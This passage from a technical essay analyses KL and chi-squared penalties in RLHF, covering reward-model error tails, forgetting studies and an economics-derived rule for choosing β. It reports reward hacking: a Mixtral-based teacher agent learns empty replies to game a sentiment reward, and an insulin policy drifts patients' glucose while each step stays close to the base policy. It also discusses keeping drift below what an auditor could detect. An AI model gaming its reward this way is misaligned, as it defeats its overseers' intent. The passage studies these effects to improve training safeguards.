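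Light tails are better, but only if error and utility are independent. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(proxy reward/β), which is exp(utility/β) times exp(error/β). Under independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of utility, so optimization raises utility as if there were no error, provided the tails are thin enough for these averages to be finite. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error can be large in either direction for responses within one standard deviation of average quality but is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher proxy reward never raises average utility more than one standard deviation above the mean, because the responses with the highest proxy reward are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence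 between error and utility explains why gold reward falls in other experiments even though reward models look light-tailed.

Their own evidence comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Scores were close to a bell curve for the smaller model on 30,000 random token sequences and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Llama would almost never write the best text the search found, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.026.

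This is somewhat reassuring about those two models. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about responses with a probability of one in a billion, which the first row of the table depends on, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### A base model that is only a prediction

So far, p has been the base model's probability of a behavior, but developers usually care more about how likely the people whose writing the model learned to predict would be to do it. A model can assign a small probability to something those people would never do, because its data does not rule it out.

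*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it matters whether KL is measured against the base model or against a trusted person. Suppose the person never takes some action, while the base model and the fine-tuned model each take it 1% of the time. The KL between the two models is zero, and the KL from the person to the base model is only 0.01 nats. But the KL from the fine-tuned model to the person is infinite, because the fine-tuned model sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

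One theorem about KL limits concerns an idealized predictor that gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more weight to those with shorter programs. These explanations include variants that behave identically to another explanation until some new event occurs, then switch to maximizing reward. If describing the event and the switch takes b extra bits, the variant gets at least 2^−b times the weight of the original. Past data cannot lower this ratio, because the event has never happened. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow the variant indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most b bits, or 0.69b nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

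Real language models are not predictors of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the Mixtral base model. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student, while Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The agent's design limited its KL from Mixtral to a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token episode.

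With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few blank lines Mixtral itself was likely to produce more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it gave empty replies only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

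When the episode was longer but the total KL budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token, because the KL per token from a one-time switch falls as the text gets longer.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent must be more than 10 nats from real human conversation, because they doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 (about e^10) would keep silent like this. That threshold applies to an agent that always falls silent. By the bound above, an agent that does so half the time could stay within 10 nats even if the reference probability were one in 2 billion. The experiment is better evidence that a modest budget can permit a bad policy than that the budget understates the distance from people. They acknowledge that it also leaves part of the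 theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, the KL from this policy is at least as large as the KL from the trusted person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build such a policy efficiently.

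Capping total variation, which limits detectability directly, would be worse than limiting KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, only actions that maximize the flawed reward gain probability, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a cap of 0.1, the optimizer can move a tenth of the probability to the highest-scoring response, even if the base policy would never produce it. A finite KL limit rules out any response to which the base policy assigns zero probability.

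### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL does. It is the average of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over responses from π, minus one. Applying the yes-or-no argument to chi-squared gives

a ≤ p + √(χ² p(1 − p))

The quantilizer at 6 nats has a chi-squared divergence of 402 from the base model. If a policy's chi-squared divergence is limited to 402, a behavior that appears in one in a million of the base model's responses can appear in at most 2% of the policy's. A KL limit of 6 nats allows up to 48%.

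*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With both penalties, it can multiply it by at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. When R/β is 10, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11.

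Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability of a response and the base model's, and the new method uses the ratio plus its logarithm. Given enough data, the resulting policy provably does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the preference data covers well. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and the constants in the error bound grow exponentially with the range of the reward.

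Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for rewards that are merely correlated with the true one. If the correlation is r on the base policy's behavior, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

The Gaussian shift at 6 nats gains 3.46 in proxy reward, but its chi-squared divergence is about 163,000, so the formula guarantees a true gain only if the correlation r is above 0.9999. For the quantilizer at the same KL, an r of 0.988 is enough. Both thresholds are demanding for a learned reward, though a policy can improve without a guarantee.

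In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The next table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best coefficient they found for each penalty.

| Policy | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

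Each penalty prevented the collapse. Chi-squared's advantage over KL, 0.13, is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the evidence that it gives better models is weak. Chi-squared's smaller spread across seeds may be the more useful result.

In their other environments, what the penalty compared mattered more. In one simulation, a policy gave insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on cost. The policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its individual actions stayed close to the base policy's while patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the difference in actions gave no improvement over the base policy with either divergence. Penalizing the difference in the states that patients reached, or in states and actions together, worked much better with both. The two approaches are equivalent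 for a chatbot that writes a single response, but not for an agent whose actions have later consequences.

### Large but harmless drift

KL can also be large when nothing important has changed. If a fine-tuned model opens every reply with a greeting that its base model uses in one of every 400 replies, the greeting adds about 6 nats of KL per reply, but users get the same answers.

A model can also drift from its base without losing its abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained by supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning model had a larger KL divergence from the base model, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities and more of the internal components that support them.

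Some theory links KL to forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before training. By Pinsker's inequality, an average score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most √(KL/2), with KL measured on prompts from the old task. *TMS* (2026) uses this kind of argument to bound forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound from KL per token. Over 1,000 tokens, even 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, which permits a drop of 0.71.

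### Does KL predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL on the new task predicted losses on old ones, which this theory does not explain. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They varied the training settings to get dozens of models, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. A quadratic curve in KL(ρ‖π), the opposite direction from the usual KL, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across both methods.

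They studied the relationship more closely in a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd and also recognized clothing. After further training on digits alone, KL(ρ‖π) explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Lambert quotes this higher figure, which does not come from language models. The usual KL(π‖ρ) explained 93%. Total variation, which measures how easily a tester could tell which model produced a single output, explained only 80%.

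In a more direct test on the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the least KL, then trained the network on those labels with supervised fine-tuning. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the distribution a model learns affects forgetting more than the algorithm used to train it, at least in a network this small.

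Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the correlation between KL(ρ‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The exceptions are large:

| Model and training | New task | KL(ρ‖π) | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
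|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, reinforcement learning | Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 (a gain) |
| Llama 1B, supervised on another model's answers | Arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, supervised on its own correct answers | General knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, supervised on its own correct answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |

Chen and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning hardly changed forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They instead attribute the limited forgetting to the training data, which consists of responses from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its data from the current model at the start of each pass.

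Other attempts to reproduce the link between KL and forgetting have had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models per comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that KL tracked forgetting under evolutionary strategies, which train by trying random changes to the weights, but that with GRPO, accuracy on the old task stayed stable over a wide range of KL. KL may therefore be better for separating methods that forget from those that don't than for predicting how much a particular reinforcement learning run will forget.

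## Could a detection target set the coefficient?

Economists have a rule for choosing a KL penalty from the error rate of a statistical test. A developer fine-tuning a model could use the same arithmetic to calculate a KL target and a coefficient β from a tolerated error rate and a number of responses. The reasoning behind the rule applies less well to fine-tuning, because economists use the test to decide which fears about the economy are reasonable, while a developer would use it to limit a change they want.

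### How economists choose the penalty

Stocks have earned much more than safe bonds, and plausible levels of risk aversion explain only a small part of the difference. The rest may reflect investors' fear that their model of the economy is wrong. Enough fear could explain any difference in returns, so economists need a way to decide how much is reasonable. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed that investors should guard only against models that are hard to rule out with the available data.

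In this theory, the investor has an approximating model of the economy, and an imaginary opponent replaces it with a worse one. The opponent incurs a penalty of θ for each nat of KL between the two models. The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−v/θ), where v is the outcome's value to the investor, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy π*, with θ in place of β and −v in place of the reward.

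The economist then finds θ by trial:

1. Pick a value of θ and compute the worst-case model.
2. Calculate or simulate how often a likelihood-ratio test would choose the wrong model, given as much data as history provides.
3. If the test would err too rarely, raise θ, because the data should already have ruled out such a bad model. If it would err too often, lower θ.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture based on 2009 work by Barillas and colleagues, calibrates θ using 235 quarters of postwar US data and a tolerated average error of 10%, which gives a value of 5.98. In the approximating model, consumption grows by an average of 0.495% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The worst-case model lowers the average by 0.167 standard deviations, to 0.41%. The KL is half the square of 0.167, or 0.014 nats a quarter, which adds up to 3.3 nats over the period. The shift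 is hard to see in any one quarter, but it leaves consumption about 18% lower by the end.

The θ that gives a particular error can differ greatly between models. If consumption tended to return to a trend, QuantEcon's θ would have to fall to about 1.2 to keep the error at 10%. Anderson and colleagues get almost the same error, 9.9%, with a θ of 0.071 in a model of household saving over 200 quarters. They conclude that economists should adjust θ to each model instead of treating it as a constant. Developers have a similar problem with β, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward.

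Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that this procedure gives a different θ for every decision problem. They instead choose the error rates and the length of the test first, then calculate the permitted distance before considering any decision. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, they allow 3.08 nats in total. Their test covers future data rather than past data, which the investor has already used to build the model. It lasts as long as the investor expects the economy to keep working in the same way.

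### From an error rate to β

A developer could follow the same steps with the base policy ρ as the approximating model, the fine-tuned policy π as the worst-case model, and N responses in place of the quarters. The developer first chooses N and a tolerated average error ε.

In the Gaussian case, the log-likelihood ratio of a response from π has a mean of KL and a variance of 2·KL. Over N independent responses, the total has a mean of N·KL and a standard deviation of √(2N·KL). For responses from ρ, the mean is −N·KL and the standard deviation is the same. The best test puts its threshold at zero, which is √(N·KL/2) standard deviations from either mean. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability ε, which is 1.28 for an ε of 10%. Setting √(N·KL/2) equal to z gives

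KL = 2z²/N

The optimal policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the base policy's rewards on one prompt, so

β = σ/√(2·KL) = σ√N/(2z)

The next table uses an ε of 10%. The last column is the average gain in reward under the optimal policy, which is σ²/β.

| Responses in the window (N) | KL target per response (nats) | β | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.39σ | 2.6σ |
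| 10 | 0.33 | 1.2σ | 0.81σ |
| 100 | 0.033 | 3.9σ | 0.26σ |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 12σ | 0.08σ |
| 10,000 | 0.00033 | 39σ | 0.03σ |

The familiar 6-nat target exceeds even the budget for one response. For the error to stay at 10%, the tester could see only about half a response.

The choice of N usually matters more than the choice of ε. Letting the tester's error rate fall from 10% to 5% raises the one-response budget from 3.3 to 5.4 nats. The budget changes drastically only if the tester can do little better than guessing, and an error rate of 40% lowers it to 0.13 nats. Widening the window from one response to 10,000 divides the budget by 10,000 and the gain in reward by 100.

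Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound on the error that is easier to compute, which is exp(−N·KL/4)/2 in the Gaussian case. The bound is loose. For 200 quarters and a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, it gives 22%, while the actual error is 10%. A developer who set the bound to 10% would allow 6.4 nats for one response, and the actual error would be only 3.6%.

The formula can also fail in both directions when the evidence is not Gaussian. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.17 nats, just inside the one-response budget, but its average error is 3.9% instead of 10%. The policy that copies its base 90% of the time is well over the budget at 6 nats, yet its error is 45%. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit that works for every pair of policies:

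KL ≤ 2(1 − 2ε)²/N

For an ε of 10%, this is 1.28/N, less than half the Gaussian budget.

Balter and Pelsser avoid this loss by limiting the distortion at every moment instead of on average. They prove that a model within that limit, even one whose distortion varies at random, is never easier to detect than a model whose distortion stays constant at the limit. But the proof covers processes that move continuously, whereas a single token can carry dozens of nats.

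### Holding a small target during training

The formula for β assumes Gaussian rewards and training that reaches the optimum, so a developer would do better to give the KL target to an adaptive controller. This works less well for small targets because of sampling noise. Over a batch of 1,024 responses, the standard error of the average log-likelihood ratio is about 2% of the target at 6 nats, but about a quarter of the target at 0.033 nats. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used clips relative errors at 20%, so noise alone would often reach that limit. Schulman's k3 estimator would reduce the standard error at the smaller target to about 4.5% of the target.

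Numerical noise is also a problem. For 500-token responses, 0.033 nats is about 0.00007 nats per token. The BF16 noise in the section on auditors was 0.0011 nats per token, about 17 times as much. The developer would have to compute both policies' probabilities with the same program and at higher precision.

If the tester's window is one response, the per-token budget depends on response length. At an ε of 10%, the budget is 0.14 nats per token for 24-token responses and 0.0005 for the 6,504-token responses of the reasoning model discussed earlier.

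A tester might instead see a fixed number of tokens, for example 50,000. The budget is then 0.00007 nats per token, which allows 0.033 nats for a 500-token response and 0.43 nats for a 6,504-token one. Economists also have to choose a unit, but the choice matters less. Anderson and colleagues mention that they could have counted 600 months instead of 200 quarters, but in their continuous-time models the evidence depends on the length of the history, not on how finely it is divided.

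### Owning both models

Economists can't choose how much data they have. It took almost 59 years to accumulate 235 quarters, and nobody can run the postwar economy again. The investor in Anderson and colleagues' work cares less about the distant future than about the present, so waiting for enough data to settle the question isn't worthwhile. A developer, however, can choose N, because they can generate a million responses from each policy and look up their exact probabilities.

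If N is as large as the developer's computers allow, the KL target approaches zero and β grows without limit, which amounts to not training the model. The same limit makes sense for an investor. In Balter and Pelsser's version, the set of feared models shrinks to nothing as the test gets longer, so the investor trusts the original model.

Another difference is that the worst-case model is a possibility the investor fears, while a developer already knows that π has replaced ρ. Anderson and colleagues allow that the worst-case model may exist only in the investor's head, with the approximating model producing all the data. The test checks whether the investor's fear is plausible, and the developer has no such fear to check.

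Economists also treat difficulty of detection as a reason to worry. The worst-case model matters because it could go undetected even though consumption is 18% lower under it. The transferred rule would instead count hard-to-detect drift as acceptable, even though a rare harmful behavior can become much more common while KL stays small.

The most important practical objection is that the test counts wanted improvement as drift. Suppose the base model solves each problem in a set half the time, and a program checks the answers perfectly. A budget of 0.033 nats would let accuracy rise to only about 63%. The developer would be giving up correct answers to keep a tester from noticing the improvement.

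### Where a window or a tolerance could come from

One reply is that a real monitor has a finite window, even if the developer does not. The text-only auditor in Gao, Liang and Guestrin's experiments collected 250 responses. An ideal tester with 250 responses would have an average error of 10% at a KL of 0.013 nats. Training a model to stay just below what an auditor can detect would make little sense, since the audit could not then find anything. But a developer might reasonably promise customers that an update will not noticeably change a product they have built on the model. If a typical customer compares 20 responses, the Gaussian formula gives a target of 0.16 nats.

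Companies that monitor the inputs to their AI systems have had a similar problem with fixed thresholds. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) discusses the Population Stability Index, which adds the KLs in both directions between an old and a new mix of inputs. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 calls for action. Neither number depends on the sample size. Ba uses a correction from Yurdakul and Naranjo (2021) to compare the index with the variation that sampling alone would cause. With five categories of input and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.19 for two samples of 100 and 0.019 for two samples of 1,000. An index of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable in the smaller samples but strong evidence of drift in the larger ones. This supports calibrating a drift threshold to a window, but a calibrated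 threshold only separates real change from noise. It does not show whether the change matters, and Ba does not apply it to training.

If N came from the reward model's training data, much as it comes from historical data in economics, the KL target would shrink as the data grew, even though more data makes the reward model more trustworthy. The main reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton learned from 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 responses, which would give a target of about 0.00002 nats. Ten times as much data would lower it tenfold. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived rises slowly with more data, which is more sensible.

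A developer can avoid choosing N by starting from a change that people already accept. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance of their behavioral test this way. For toxicity, they measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when only its sampling settings changed, and got a distance of 0.0038. For translation, they compared Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt, and got 0.0072. A new model fails the test only if its scores move further than the tolerance.

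The translation test also shows that a detectable change can be an improvement. The worked examples raised Llama 3's average score from 0.168 to 0.177. A different model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test flagged it in nearly every run after 100 samples. Richter and colleagues expected this because Aya is much better at translation.

The distances of 0.0038 and 0.0072 can't serve as KL targets because they are not in nats, but a developer could set a target by measuring, in nats, a change it already accepts. Many developers accept quantized copies of their models. At the per-token KLs that Yang and colleagues measured for a small Qwen model, a 500-token response from an 8-bit copy would differ from the original by 0.2 to 1 nat, and one from a 4-bit copy by 50 to 80 nats. The budget would therefore depend heavily on which copy the developer considered acceptable. Equal KLs also don't imply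 equal risks, because reinforcement learning may steer a model toward its reward model's mistakes, which rounding errors don't do.

The detection rule makes more sense when it covers only behavior that should not change. Suppose the base model refuses 2% of ordinary requests, and the developer wants a tester who counts refusals in 1,000 responses to have an average error rate of at least 10%. The refusal rate could then rise to about 3.2%, and everything else about the responses could change freely. Hansen and Sargent (2016) made a related refinement in economics in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*. They let the investor name particular models to guard against, alongside the unspecified ones, and set the size of the whole group using a measure of how hard models are to tell apart.

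Such a test needs a way to score the behavior. Richter and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable score for deception, and that it is still unclear how to set a tolerance for several behaviors at once. A limit on refusals would also need its own penalty during training, so it would not determine β. Developers sometimes protect particular abilities without any test. According to Lambert, the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, added a reward for predicting pretraining text after they saw performance fall on public language benchmarks.

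### β as protection against errors in the reward

β can also be read as a measure of how wrong the reward might be. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the KL penalty as protection against an opponent who changes the reward.

For a single response, let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response y, with a negative value if it underrates it. The opponent can choose any errors for which the average of exp(Δ/β) over responses from ρ is at most 1. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the policy's average true reward is then at least

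(average r under π) − β KL(π‖ρ)

This is exactly what training maximizes, so training finds the policy with the best guarantee.

The opponent does the most damage by setting Δ(y) equal to the penalty, β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). In the film example with a β of 1, these worst errors equal the reward model's scores, so the true reward is zero for every response. The fine-tuned policy therefore has a guaranteed average of zero, compared with −0.585 for the base policy. This guarantees only the level of reward, not an improvement over the base policy, because the base policy would also earn zero under these errors.

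The condition on the errors allows bigger mistakes on rarer responses, which fits the concern that reward models are least reliable on unusual text. With a β of 0.29σ, which gives 6 nats in the Gaussian case, the reward model could overrate a group of responses with a total base probability of one in a million by 3.8 standard deviations and still meet the condition, provided it underrated all the others by 0.2. A developer could instead estimate how badly the reward model misjudges rare responses, then choose a β that allows errors of that size.

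Under this approach, a reward model trained on more comparisons should make smaller errors, so the developer can lower β and let the policy drift further. The detection rule instead raises β and allows less drift when the tester has more responses, because a larger sample makes smaller changes detectable.

The comparison also explains why the economists' rule does not fit fine-tuning. In economics, the opponent chooses the tilted distribution, and a high θ means the investor has little to fear. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses the tilted distribution while the opponent changes the reward, and a high β protects against large errors. A test that restrains the opponent in economics would therefore restrain the developer here. The adversarial reading does fit, but it has not been shown to help choose β for language models, since Brekelmans and colleagues ran their experiments in a small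 grid world.

### How developers choose β instead

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no training recipe that sets β from a detection error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model has errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as how heavily moving away from the reference policy is penalized, but does not derive its value from a test. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) comes closest, because differential privacy also limits what an observer can distinguish. However, it concerns whether the output reveals one person's data in the training set, not drift from the base model.

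A more direct method is to train with several coefficients and compare the results. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did this for PPO and a new algorithm, and plotted reward on held-out prompts against final KL. The differences between the algorithms appeared to be mostly noise, and reward did not change steadily with KL. A developer may therefore need several runs at each coefficient to choose between nearby values. That precision may be unnecessary, because the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted have broad peaks.

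Held-out prompts do not protect against a flawed reward model, since it will give the same exploits high scores on new prompts. A separate reward model is a better check, and human judgment is better still. To choose β by human judgment, a developer could train a model at each of several values and ask people to compare each model's answers with the base model's.

Detection theory can help plan that comparison. If people prefer a fine-tuned model's answers 60% of the time, each judgment provides about 0.02 nats of evidence against the hypothesis of no preference. About 160 judgments then bring the average error down to 10%. The number of judgments needed depends on how strongly people prefer the new answers, not on the KL between the two models.
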